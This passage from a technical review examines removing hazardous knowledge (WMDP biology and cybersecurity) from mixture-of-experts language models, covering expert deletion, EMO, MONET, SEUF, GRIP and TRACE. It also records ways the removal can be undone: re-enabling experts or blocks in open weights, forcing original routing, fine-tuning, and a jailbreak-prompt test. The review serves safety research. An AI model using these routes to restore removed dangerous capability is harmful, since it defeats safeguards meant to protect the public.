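| 23 | "Therefore" 55%, "So" 46%, "But" 38% |
| 0 | "pills" 92%, "login" 82%, "password" 81% |

Expert 7 seems to specialize in religion, while expert 23 mostly handles connecting words. Expert 0 handles both medicines and passwords, so deleting it to remove pharmacology would also affect text about logging in. Expert 3 is among the most used on books, probably because it handles words about families, which books mention more often than scientific papers do. A router that responded only to individual words would therefore appear to prefer certain domains. This matters for removal because a text on dangerous virology consists largely of words that also occur in harmless biology.

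*OpenMoE* (2024) reported that its model's experts specialised little by domain or programming language and somewhat more by natural language. For many individual tokens, however, the router chose the same few experts whatever the context.

Word choice explains only part of the difference between domains in newer models. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared the neurons selected for different domains. In OLMoE, the selections for two domains overlapped by 23.68% when the comparison included all tokens, and by 48.24% when it included only tokens found in all 18 groups of text. Even for the shared tokens, then, the model used partly different neurons in different domains. Many of the domain-specific neurons were in experts that served several domains. If this is right, a whole expert is too coarse a unit for removing a subject, and a developer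 would have to find the right neurons inside it, as in a dense MLP.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks. One expert in layer 4 of OLMoE, for example, responds to patent and legal citations. A model that lost this expert might cite cases badly but retain much of its legal knowledge. The paper also reports a few experts, mostly in the middle and later layers, that come close to covering a domain.

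### When routing settles, and the effect of load balancing

Muennighoff and colleagues compared OLMoE's checkpoints with the finished model to see when routing settles. Router saturation is the share of a token's selected experts that the finished model also selects, averaged over tokens. If a checkpoint sends a token to eight experts and the finished model uses six of them, saturation for that token is 75%. Random routing would give 12.5%. Saturation reached up to about 60% after 20 billion tokens, within the first 1% of pretraining, and up to about 80% by 40% of the way through. Later layers settled sooner than earlier ones, and the first layer was by far the slowest.

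These results fit the finding that OLMoE's important neurons settle early, and they strengthen the case for steering subjects into chosen experts from early in pretraining. The load-balancing term may work against such steering, but developers can't simply drop it. When Muennighoff and colleagues did a trial run without it, the first layer sent nearly every token to one expert, and later to two, leaving the others almost unused.

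Falke and colleagues found that they could reduce the conflict by having the balancing term cover more text at once. They trained small models with 32 experts, 4 of them active, on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, so that each language could have four experts of its own. If the balancing term covers a single Thai article, it pushes that article's tokens towards all 32 experts, including those that might otherwise specialise in Hebrew. If it covers 64 sequences in various languages, the experts can specialise and still receive similar amounts of work. The type of balancing method made little difference. The finding also held when they increased the model's size from 270 million to 9.6 billion total parameters, making it one of the few results on expert specialisation tested directly across scale.

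In the same experiments, Falke and colleagues built a router that sent tokens to experts by language, as a standard for judging the learned routers. Sending every token by language gave the worst predictions. Predictions were best when the rule applied only to the half or so of tokens that a classifier could assign to a language most confidently, and the router placed the rest freely. Digits, punctuation and many names belong to no single language. Subjects within one language share far more of their words than Thai and Hebrew do, so separating virology from the rest of biology should be considerably harder.

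### EMO and its document pools

In early 2026, the evidence suggested that standard training produces experts for kinds of words and narrow tasks more readily than experts for subjects. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) changed the training to encourage subject experts. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the model in May 2026.

In EMO, the router first selects a pool of experts for the whole document, and every token must use experts from that pool. Most documents keep to one subject, so pools can come to match subjects without the data labels that some other methods use to assign experts.

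To form a pool of d experts, the training procedure averages the router's probabilities over all tokens in the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. It sets the other probabilities to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and then selects the top k experts for each token as usual. In a toy example, a three-token document passes through a layer with four experts, with d = 2 and k = 1:

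| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "ribosome" | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| "protein" | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

Experts 2 and 3 form the pool. A standard router would send "the" to expert 1, but here it goes to expert 3, whose probability rises to 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. In a document about football, "the" would probably go to a different expert.

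Two further choices made this work. The balancing term had to cover many documents at once, for the reason Falke and colleagues give, or training became unstable. Wang, Bhagia and Min also drew a random pool size for each document, from 8 experts to all 127 routed ones. In shorter trial runs, with all experts available, a model trained with random pool sizes scored 38.1% on MMLU, while one trained only with pools of 32 scored 33.6%.

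The final model has 1 billion active parameters and 14 billion in total, with 128 experts per layer, one of them shared. Eight experts process each token. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final phase. For comparison, they trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data. With all experts available, EMO scored slightly higher than the standard model on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) and up to 2 percentage points lower on four other sets of tests, so the pools reduced its general ability only slightly.

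Wang, Bhagia and Min took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and grouped the tokens by their router probabilities. In the standard model, the groups corresponded to types of words, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while in EMO they corresponded to subjects, such as health, US politics and film reviews. An AI model wrote the labels, so they are only a rough guide, but a numerical comparison supports the same conclusion. For most pairs of 24 domains of web text, the standard model used its experts in similar proportions, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 (1 would mean identical proportions). In EMO, the similarity was generally below 0.4, especially in later layers. Ai2's announcement, also titled *EMO* (2026), gives the example of an article on health. In EMO, nearly all its tokens belong to the health group, while in the standard model the largest group is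 for possessives and definite articles.

The main experiment tested whether a few experts were enough for one subject. For each subject, Wang, Bhagia and Min ranked the experts in every layer by their average router probability on sample questions and kept only the highest-ranked. The table shows average MMLU accuracy over 16 subject groups, each with its own selection of experts, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

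| Experts kept | Standard, MMLU | EMO, MMLU | Standard, GSM8K | EMO, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.4% | 42.8% | 13.9% | 12.0% |
| 64 | 39.4% | 42.5% | 4.9% | 11.0% |
| 32 | 30.8% | 41.4% | 2.4% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 24.6% | 39.9% | 2.3% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 36.1% | 2.9% | 6.9% |

Overall, EMO lost about 1 percentage point when it kept 25% of its experts and about 3 points when it kept 12.5%. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively, and with 16 experts it did no better on MMLU than guessing. A more elaborate way of choosing the experts didn't prevent the large losses when few were kept.

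A developer may not need to use document pools from the beginning of pretraining. Wang, Bhagia and Min also took a standard model that had trained on 1 trillion tokens and used the pools only for the final 50 billion. With 32 experts, the resulting model scored 38.8% on MMLU, which closes about three-quarters of the gap between the standard model and EMO. Routing that settles early can evidently still change if the training rule changes later.

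### Keeping the experts for a subject is different from deleting the subject

EMO's main experiment shows that a small group of experts is sufficient for a subject. But deleting that group removes the subject only if the model can't handle the subject without it. Suppose two experts in different groups both store the fact that the pancreas produces insulin. A model that keeps either group can still name the organ that produces insulin, so each group is sufficient, but deleting one leaves the fact in the other.

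EMO's training does nothing to prevent such duplicates. When a biology document is assigned a large pool of experts, its tokens can use and update experts outside the small group that later proves sufficient for biology. EMO's shared expert may also hold some of each subject's facts, as the one in Qwen1.5-MoE appeared to.

Deleting one subject's experts would also affect other subjects. Sixteen subject groups of 32 experts each have 512 places in total, but the layer has 128 experts, so the average expert belongs to about four groups. Deleting the 32 experts for biology would remove a quarter of the layer, including many that the model also uses for other subjects. Groups of 8 experts would overlap less, but deleting a smaller group is also more likely to leave biology knowledge in the model.

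One result indirectly supports separation by subject. On MMLU's miscellaneous category, "other", small selections of EMO's experts did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min take this as evidence that each group of experts has its own limited abilities. A direct test would delete the biology experts, measure performance on biology and every other subject, and then run a relearning test. *EMO* leaves disabling experts to future work, but suggests that a developer could switch off biomedical experts where misuse is a risk. Users could switch those experts back on if the model's weights were open.

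A model that has lost its experts for prepositions and articles may fail at any question, so the standard model's collapse doesn't prove that its biology facts are spread across all the experts.

### MONET and the deletion of very small experts

In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) deleted knowledge of particular subjects from their model. They argue that an ordinary mixture-of-experts model has too few experts for the knowledge it stores, so each expert must cover unrelated things. Their model instead has 262,144 experts in each layer.

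Storing that many separate MLPs would take too much memory, so Park and colleagues build experts from interchangeable halves. In one version of the design, each layer stores 512 input matrices and 512 output matrices. Any input matrix can combine with any output matrix, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Leaving out constant terms, expert (i, j) computes

Eᵢⱼ(x) = W_downʲ · σ(W_upⁱ · x)

The router scores an expert's input and output matrices separately, and the expert's gate weight is the product of the two weights. If input matrix 7 has a weight of 0.6 and output matrix 40 has a weight of 0.5, expert (7, 40) has a gate weight of 0.3. Because experts share these matrices, the number of stored parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. One extra training term rewards confident routing, and another keeps the use of experts even. A second version, which splits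 each expert into left and right halves, performed slightly better.

Some of these experts respond to meaning as well as to words. One is active on "Bay" in "Bay Area", and a different one is active on the same letters in "Bayesian". These are hand-picked examples, so the deletion experiments are better evidence.

Park and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into 14 subjects and recorded the average probability the router gave each expert on each subject. They assigned an expert to a subject if its probability there was at least twice as high as on any other subject. An expert with a probability of 0.04 on biology and 0.015 on health, its next highest, would count as a biology expert. If its probability on health were 0.03, it would belong to no subject. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this rule assigned about 2.5% of the experts to biology and 7.5% to history, and left about two-thirds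 without a subject.

By the same rule, OLMoE had no specialised experts in any subject. This doesn't contradict the finding that one of its experts processed nearly all scientific text. That count didn't require the expert to be less active elsewhere, and exam questions on different subjects resemble one another more than scientific papers resemble novels. For OLMoE, Park and colleagues instead removed the expert that was most often the top choice for a subject. They also removed subject-specific neurons from a dense model in the style of Llama, which was about as large as MONET and trained on the same amount and kind of text. Averaging their published results over the 14 subjects gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

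| Model | Subject chosen for removal | Each other subject |
|---|---|---|
| MONET | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Dense model | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | −4.9 | −2.2 |

Scores in the chosen subject fell about twice as much as scores in the others in OLMoE and the dense model, and about fifteen times as much in MONET. By this measure, an ordinary mixture of experts was no easier to divide by subject than a dense model, which is direct evidence against a ready-made biology expert. The comparison between models is rough, because each lost a different share of its parameters and OLMoE had more knowledge to lose. Removing OLMoE's top chemistry expert lowered its scores by 4.5 points in chemistry, but by 6.7 in biology and 7.6 in physics. In MONET, the side effects were mostly in related subjects. Removing its biology experts lowered scores by 4.7 points in biology, 1.9 in health and less than 1 in every other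 subject.

The deletions were precise but had a small effect. Park and colleagues report MMLU scores of about 34% to 36% for MONET models of this size, roughly 10 points above guessing. The average loss of 2.7 points in the chosen subject is only about a quarter of that advantage. The rest may depend on the many experts without a subject, or on the attention layers.

The effects were larger in a version of MONET trained on computer code. Removing its Python experts lowered the share of Python problems solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, while the other five languages lost 1.1 points on average. Removing the JavaScript experts lowered the JavaScript score by only 9.1 points, even though the rule had assigned JavaScript by far the most experts. Without its Python experts, the model sometimes responded to an unfinished Python function with a shell script or code resembling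 C. It might have lost its knowledge of Python or only its tendency to write it. Park and colleagues measured scores directly after deletion and did not run a relearning test.

Building experts from shared halves creates a further problem for open-weight models. Expert (7, 40) shares its input matrix with 511 other experts and its output matrix with another 511. Park and colleagues can block that one combination while the model runs, but erasing its weights would change 1,022 other experts. Unless every expert that uses a matrix belongs to the unwanted subject, that matrix has to stay in the published file, and a user could remove the block.

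## What goes wrong when unlearning methods made for dense models are applied to mixture-of-experts models?

Standard training rarely produces an expert that a developer can delete to remove one subject, so developers usually use unlearning on a finished model instead. Researchers designed the common unlearning methods for dense models, and the formulas have no term for a router.

### Four unlearning objectives

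Each method fine-tunes the model to lower a number called the objective. The forget loss is the part of the objective that concerns the forget set. Let E_f and E_r be the model's ordinary next-token errors on the forget set and the retain set, respectively.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. It minimises

−E_f

so the model gets steadily worse at predicting the forget text. The formula sets no limit on how much worse, and it does nothing to protect other knowledge. Gradient difference adds some protection by minimising

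−E_f + λE_r

where λ is the weight given to the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also puts a floor under the forget loss:

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) + λE_r

Here p is the probability the model gives the forget text, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β controls how soon the forget loss levels off. The push to forget weakens as p falls. With β = 1, cutting p to a tenth of p₀ lowers the forget loss from 1.39 to 0.19, and cutting it to a hundredth of p₀ lowers the loss by only another 0.17.

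RMU works on hidden states instead of predictions. It minimises

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where x_f and x_r are forget and retain tokens, h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's hidden state there, u is the random direction, c sets how far to push forget tokens along it, and α is the weight given to protecting retain tokens.

### How the forget loss can fall while the knowledge stays

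*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested all four methods on two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE (14.3 billion total parameters, 2.7 billion active) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16 billion total, 2.4 billion active), and two dense models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The mixture-of-experts models usually lost much more general knowledge than the dense ones. Before unlearning, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 41.9% on the cybersecurity part of WMDP and 59.8% on MMLU. RMU lowered the WMDP score to 26.1%, close to guessing, but also lowered the MMLU score to 35.6%.

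Zhuang and colleagues attribute the damage to expert selection shift, a change in which experts the router selects. They describe a failure that develops in four steps:

1. At first, a few experts do most of the work on the forget text. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 6 to 9 of the 64 routed experts in a layer process most of its tokens.
2. Training then makes whatever weight changes lower the forget loss. Sending the tokens to other experts is one such change, because experts that rarely process the subject predict its text badly.
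3. Once the router stops selecting the original experts for forget text, that text no longer updates them, so they keep much of what they knew.
4. The newly selected experts receive the updates instead. The updates damage the other knowledge that these experts store, and MMLU falls.

Zhuang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to DeepSeek-V2-Lite and found that the overlap between its original and current expert selections on forget text declined steadily as the forget loss fell. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for this change in expert selection. A router is a single matrix that controls every expert in its layer, so changing it is an easy way to change the output. The paper reports that unlearning objectives had larger gradients for router weights than for expert weights.

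Zhuang and colleagues also applied gradient ascent to only the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE. The model's WMDP score fell to 25.3% and its MMLU score to 29.8%, but the expert weights had not changed, so all the facts stored in them remained.

### Why freezing the router does not prevent the shift

Freezing the routers and training only the experts does not guarantee that tokens will still go to the same experts. A router selects experts using both its weights and the token's vector, and that vector comes from earlier layers, where unlearning may have changed the experts.

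The earlier toy layer has router rows (0, 1), (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, −1), and it sends each token to two experts. For a token that arrives as (1, 2), the scores are 2, 0.5, 1 and −1, so the router selects experts 1 and 3. If unlearning changes an expert in the previous layer, the same token might arrive as (2, 0.5) instead. The scores would then be 0.5, 1, 2 and 1.5, and the router would select experts 3 and 4. Expert 1 would drop from the highest score to the lowest without any change to the router.

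In two experiments, leaving the routers unchanged did not prevent MMLU scores from falling. Zhuang and colleagues used gradient ascent on only the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE, and MMLU still fell to 32.4%. Zhu and colleagues froze the routers of Qwen3-30B-A3B during RMU, and MMLU fell from about 70% to 32%, slightly below the 35% they got with the routers free to change.

### Routing stability

Zhu and colleagues measure the shift with routing stability, the Jaccard overlap between the experts that the router selects for a token before and after unlearning:

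routing stability = experts in both selections ÷ experts in either selection

The overlap is the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning, divided by the number of different experts in the two selections. It is averaged over retain text and all layers. If a router selects eight experts each time and six are the same, the two selections contain ten different experts, so the overlap is 6/10, or 0.6. If four are the same, the overlap is only 4/12, or 0.33, even though half of the original selection remains.

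With gradient difference, routing stability in Qwen3-30B-A3B fell to 0.21, so fewer than three of the eight experts stayed the same. It was 0.43 with RMU and 0.57 with RMU and frozen routers. Random selection from the model's 128 experts would give about 0.03, so even in the worst case, much of the original routing survived.

The score mainly shows whether ordinary text still reaches its usual experts, because Zhu and colleagues measure it on retain text, whereas the shift that Zhuang and colleagues describe is on forget text. A score near 1 therefore does not show that a model has forgotten anything. Using the score also means treating the original model's routing as the ideal, but, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, a model that had never seen the forget text might have learned different routing.

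### SEUF, which unlearns one expert

Zhuang and colleagues' remedy, the Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework (SEUF), changes only one expert and its router weights. To choose the expert, it runs a sample of forget text through the model and selects the one with the highest average gate weight in the whole model. About 100,000 tokens were enough for a stable ranking. It then freezes all other weights and applies any of the usual unlearning objectives.

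SEUF adds an anchor loss to keep the router sending the forget text to that expert. The loss is the squared distance between the router's output and a target of 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the rest. If a layer has four experts and the third is chosen, the target is (0, 0, 1, 0). A router output of (0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1) then gives a loss of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22, and training lowers it by sending more of the forget text to expert 3.

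The table shows the scores of Qwen1.5-MoE after each method, with and without SEUF. Before unlearning, the model scored 41.9% on WMDP-Cyber and 59.8% on MMLU.

| Objective | WMDP-Cyber, alone | MMLU, alone | WMDP-Cyber, with SEUF | MMLU, with SEUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.5% | 33.9% | 29.9% | 50.1% |
| Gradient difference | 29.6% | 29.7% | 24.5% | 53.0% |
| NPO | 34.5% | 46.1% | 32.0% | 54.7% |
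| RMU | 26.1% | 35.6% | 25.4% | 53.5% |

Adding SEUF preserved far more general knowledge while changing only 0.06% of the model's parameters. The largest gain was on RWKU, a benchmark for removing facts about famous people, where adding SEUF to RMU raised MMLU from 24.2% to 59.8%. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it raised MMLU from 45.4% to 54.2%, although the WMDP-Cyber score was 3 points higher than with RMU alone.

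The anchor loss seems to have contributed little. In a test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with gradient ascent, removing it lowered MMLU only from 54.9% to 54.4%, and the model still forgot the RWKU facts completely. Zhuang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the half-point difference may be chance. The benefit probably came from updating so little of the model. If only one expert changes, the layers before it stay the same, so its router receives the same vectors as before.

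It is also doubtful that the chosen expert stored the hazardous knowledge. When Zhuang and colleagues applied RMU to a random expert in Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP-Cyber fell only to 35.1%, so the choice of expert clearly mattered in that model. But in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using a random expert lowered the score to 27.2%, compared with 28.6% for the chosen expert, and MMLU fell only 2.4 points more. An expert that sends nonsense to later layers can lower a score whether or not it stored the relevant facts.

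### GRIP, which restricts changes to the router

In January 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed Geometric Routing Invariance Preservation (GRIP), which lets unlearning change all the experts but restricts changes to the routers. Each expert's row of router weights may change only in ways that leave the expert's score unchanged on the retain tokens that use it. On other retain tokens, the score may rise, but not enough for the expert to be selected.

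The update to a router row must be at right angles to the vectors of the retain tokens that use the expert. The allowed updates form a null space, and GRIP projects each proposed update into it. Suppose a retain token has the vector (1, 2) and the proposed update to the row is (−0.3, −0.4). This would lower the token's score by 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. Removing the part of the update that points along (1, 2) leaves (−0.08, 0.04), which changes the score by −0.08 + 0.08 = 0. For a forget token with the vector (2, 1), the original update would have lowered the score by 1.0, but the projected one lowers it by only 0.12. Protecting the routing of retain text can therefore also limit the rerouting of forget text.

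GRIP may not do much to stop the rerouting of forget tokens that differ from the retain text, because it restricts changes to a router row only in the directions that the retain vectors occupy. The hidden states of Qwen3-30B-A3B have 2,048 dimensions, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that the retain vectors for a typical expert occupy about 50 of them. The router row can still change in the remaining directions, which number nearly 2,000.

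A faster variant of GRIP runs ordinary unlearning first and repairs the routers afterwards. For each layer, it calculates the router weights that best restore the router's original scores on retain text, given the altered vectors that now reach the layer. Training takes 1.21 times as long as it does without GRIP, compared with 1.71 times for the version that projects every update.

These are Zhu and colleagues' results for RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained each version until its WMDP score was near chance, so that the MMLU scores would be comparable.

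| Version | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | Routing stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 26% | 35% | 0.43 |
| Frozen routers | 26% | 32% | 0.57 |
| SEUF | 25% | 58% | 0.89 |
| GRIP, during training | 24% | 65% | 0.96 |
| GRIP, after training | 28% | 66% | 0.99 |

GRIP also preserved more general knowledge than SEUF on Qwen1.5-MoE, scoring 61% to 63% on MMLU against SEUF's 53%. GRIP's scores are higher than the 59.8% that Zhuang and colleagues measured for the original model, probably because only Zhu and colleagues included worked examples in the prompt. MMLU scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable. On MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text, GRIP raised RMU's score for retained knowledge from 14.2 to about 40.

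Zhu and colleagues devised a test called expert forcing to look for knowledge in experts that the router bypasses after unlearning. They took hazardous questions for which the router's selection of experts had changed and made the unlearned model use the experts that the original model would have selected. Forcing raised accuracy from 26% to 37% for the model unlearned with plain RMU, from 25% to 33% with SEUF, and from 24% to 27% with GRIP.

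This supports the claim that unlearning leaves some knowledge in bypassed experts, but 37% is only 12 points above guessing. Given its size, the original model probably scored well above 37% on the same questions. If so, rerouting explains only part of the forgetting, and changed weights would explain the rest. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the set of questions with shifted routing differs between methods.

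In one control experiment, Zhu and colleagues restricted routing on forget text instead of retain text, and MMLU reached only 41%. If most of the damage came from forget tokens arriving at the wrong experts, as in Zhuang and colleagues' account, restricting their routing should have prevented more of it. The result suggests that more of the damage comes from ordinary text no longer reaching its usual experts.

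### TRACE, which rebalances the retain set

In June 2026, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, proposed a different explanation. Retain text protects an expert only when the router sends some of it there, and the experts that process most of the forget text may see very little retain text. With gradient difference, the gradient for one expert is

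−(share of forget tokens it processes) × (average forget gradient) + λ × (share of retain tokens it processes) × (average retain gradient)

Suppose an expert processes 40% of the forget tokens and 2% of the retain tokens. With λ = 1, the forget term has 20 times the weight of the retain term for this expert. Raising λ to 20 would balance the two, but it would also limit forgetting in experts that already process plenty of retain text. In a dense MLP, every token uses all the weights, so this imbalance does not arise.

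The unlearning method TRACE (Targeted Routing-Aware Calibration of Experts) first selects the experts that process an unusually large share of the forget tokens. It selects those whose share exceeds a standard outlier threshold, Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles of the experts' shares. If a quarter of the experts process less than 5% of the forget tokens and a quarter process more than 11%, the threshold is 20%. Only the selected experts change during unlearning.

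TRACE then gives more weight to the retain tokens that use those experts. If 20 of 1,000 retain tokens use a selected expert, giving each a weight of 5 raises the expert's effective share from 2% to 10%. It solves for weights that bring each selected expert's retain share close to its forget share. Weights never fall below 1, and a penalty discourages very large ones. In one experiment, reweighting added about 5% to training time.

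Xie and colleagues tested it on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP with general Wikipedia text as the retain set.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: Cyber / Bio | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: Cyber / Bio | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4% / 65.4% | 59.5% | 39.5% / 58.6% | 56.7% |
| Gradient difference | 26.6% / 24.7% | 23.0% | 29.9% / 32.7% | 37.2% |
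| SEUF | 25.5% / 26.7% | 49.2% | 30.5% / 26.0% | 45.5% |
| TRACE, selected experts only | 28.1% / 25.1% | 57.3% | 25.7% / 24.2% | 53.4% |
| TRACE, with reweighting | 27.5% / 26.6% | 58.2% | 26.5% / 26.2% | 55.4% |

TRACE kept MMLU within about 1.5 points of the original model's score. Most of the improvement came from limiting which experts could change, and reweighting added only 1 or 2 points. Reweighting mattered more on MUSE-Books, where the task was to remove the text of the *Harry Potter* novels from Qwen3-30B-A3B while keeping facts from a fan encyclopedia. It raised the retained-knowledge score from 55.2 to 66.0, above the original model's 62.5, so the reweighted training had also taught the model some of the retain set.

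Another experiment helps show whether the router causes dense methods to fail. Xie and colleagues ran plain gradient difference again, but replaced the Wikipedia retain text with harmless biology and cybersecurity text, which the router sends to experts more like those that process the forget set. Gradient difference then performed about as well as TRACE on both models. Much of the damage may therefore come from a poor choice of retain text. Developers can correct this without a new method, although collecting suitable text takes more work.

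### Is one expert enough?

Zhuang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored lower on MMLU when unlearning updated more experts. They applied gradient ascent to different sets of experts and compared scores at the same level of forgetting. The model scored 51.0% with one expert updated, 46.5% with six in the same layer, and 25.7% with six in different layers. Updating shared experts along with the single chosen expert lowered the score to 35.5%, as one would expect, since shared experts process every token.

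Xie and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both argue that updating one expert is not enough, because forget text activates many experts. In Xie and colleagues' tests, TRACE, which updates several experts, preserved 9 to 10 more points on MMLU than SEUF. The difference in objectives may explain why these findings conflict with Zhuang and colleagues'. Zhuang and colleagues compared numbers of experts using gradient ascent, which, unlike TRACE, has no term for the retain set, so it updated each additional expert without protecting retained knowledge.

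*SEUF* itself also contains evidence against the one-expert rule. As a baseline, Zhuang and colleagues used gradient ascent with ESFT, a method that updates the most active experts in every layer. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, this baseline scored 27.4% on WMDP-Cyber and 51.1% on MMLU, almost the same as SEUF's 27.0% and 51.0%. The two were also nearly equal on Mixtral, the largest model they tried. Updating one expert was clearly better on Qwen1.5-MoE, where MMLU was 50.1% with SEUF and 45.1% with ESFT.

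Zhu and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen3-30B-A3B, varying the number of experts and the type of router restriction separately. The last column shows how much expert forcing raised the WMDP score.

| Router restriction | Experts updated | MMLU | Routing stability | Rise under expert forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, as in SEUF | One | 58% | 0.89 | 8 points |
| Penalty, as in SEUF | All active | 47% | 0.88 | 7 points |
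| Projection, as in GRIP | One | 60% | 0.96 | 7 points |
| Projection, as in GRIP | All active | 65% | 0.96 | 3 points |

With only a penalty on the router, updating more experts lowered the MMLU score by 11 points and barely reduced the knowledge that forcing recovered, which fits Zhuang and colleagues' advice. With the projection, updating more experts improved both results. Updating one expert may therefore be safest when routing can drift, but it is a poor choice when a method can control the drift.

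Changing one expert is often enough to bring a multiple-choice score down to guessing, but it is probably not enough to erase the knowledge, given that Bandarkar and colleagues found about 20 experts involved in an average fact in a larger model. Zhuang and colleagues tested SEUF with 400 optimised jailbreak prompts, which failed to recover the forgotten facts, but we can't tell from prompts what remains in the weights. A relearning test would be more informative, but none of the three papers includes one.

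### A dense method that worked on a mixture-of-experts model

All three papers report that standard unlearning ruins mixture-of-experts models, but Jin and colleagues found otherwise in the experiment on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B described earlier. RMU cut the biology score from 83.2% to 44.1%, while MMLU stayed at 82.4%. They used RMU as a baseline for their own method and did nothing to control routing.

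RMU also lowered WMDP-Cyber from 57.6% to 27.5%, close to guessing, while MMLU fell only to 81.8%. This suggests that the model could have forgotten more without much damage, even though 44.1% is far from guessing. Zhuang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used the same part of WMDP, at a similar level of forgetting. MMLU did not show all the damage, since the model's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 85.8% to 76.9%. Still, the MMLU score is much better than the 35% that Zhu and colleagues obtained with RMU.

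Size can't explain the difference, because Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the Qwen3-30B-A3B model that Zhu and colleagues used have similar total parameters and about 3 billion active ones each. The newer model has 256 routed experts per layer instead of 128, and adds a shared expert, which may keep some of the computation stable. But RMU severely damaged Qwen1.5-MoE, which also has a shared expert.

The choice of trainable layers is a better explanation, at least in part. Jin and colleagues let RMU change only layers 7 to 9 of 40, so routing in the earlier layers could not change, and the later routers kept their weights. RMU's second term also keeps the hidden states of retain text near their original values, so the later routers should receive almost the same vectors as before and select almost the same experts. Gradient ascent and gradient difference have no such term. But Zhuang and colleagues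 also limited RMU to three early layers, 5 to 7, and the MMLU score still collapsed, so limiting the layers isn't enough to prevent the damage.

That leaves tuning as a likely cause. For Qwen1.5-MoE, Zhuang and colleagues set the steering coefficient c to 3,000 and the retain weight α to 1,200. For Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues used 300 and 634, which are a tenth and about half of those values, though the values are not strictly comparable because hidden states differ in size between models. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 training steps at a learning rate of 0.00003. For the cybersecurity result, Jin and colleagues used a rate of 0.000005 and took a checkpoint after 92 steps. They chose that checkpoint because it had the largest gap between its MMLU and WMDP scores, which favours a good result. A gentler, shorter run would change the hidden states less and so probably change the routing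 less. Measuring routing stability in the RMU-treated Qwen3.5 would test this explanation.

Other dense methods did worse on the same model. In biology, gradient ascent reduced MMLU to 28.1%, while gradient difference and NPO left WMDP at 81.0% and 76.4%. The collapse under gradient ascent is weak evidence about routers, though, because an objective with no lower limit can also ruin a dense model.

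Unlearning methods made for dense models can therefore fail badly on mixture-of-experts models, but they don't always. Shifts in routing are one cause of failure, but whether a model collapses or keeps almost all of its MMLU score can also depend on the retain text, trainable layers and tuning. The comparisons with dense models are also poorly controlled, because Zhuang and colleagues compared models from different developers, and the dense scores in *GRIP* come from earlier papers on other models. A fairer test would apply one method, tuned with equal care, to a matched pair such as OLMo-7B and OLMoE.

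These experiments provide even less evidence about scale. The mixture-of-experts models had between 14 and 45 billion total parameters, and Zhuang and colleagues lacked the computing power to apply unlearning to all the parameters of the largest, Mixtral.

Later fine-tuning undid most of RMU's effect on Qwen3.5, as it did in Shilov and colleagues' small dense model. A method can therefore hide knowledge rather than remove it even in a model with no router.

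## How can training confine knowledge to removable parameters in a dense model?

Unlearning methods must remove knowledge that ordinary training has already spread through a model. Some researchers avoid this problem by controlling where training stores the knowledge. They reserve a small set of parameters before training, let the forget text update only those parameters, and delete them at the end.

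### Gradient routing

A language model learns by backpropagation. The training program measures the error between the model's prediction and the real next token, then works backwards through the layers to compute a gradient for every weight. The gradient measures how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly, and the program moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error.

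Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on the text. If a is the output of some part of the network and m is the mask value, the program replaces a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient pass back through it. Suppose a is 5. With m = 0, the next layer still receives 0 + 5 = 5, but no gradient flows back through a to the weights that produced it. With m = 1, training proceeds as usual, and with m = 0.25, a quarter of the gradient gets through. The mask changes which weights learn from a text and leaves the prediction on that text unchanged.

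Cloud and colleagues used this idea to remove knowledge in three steps, which they call expand, route, ablate:

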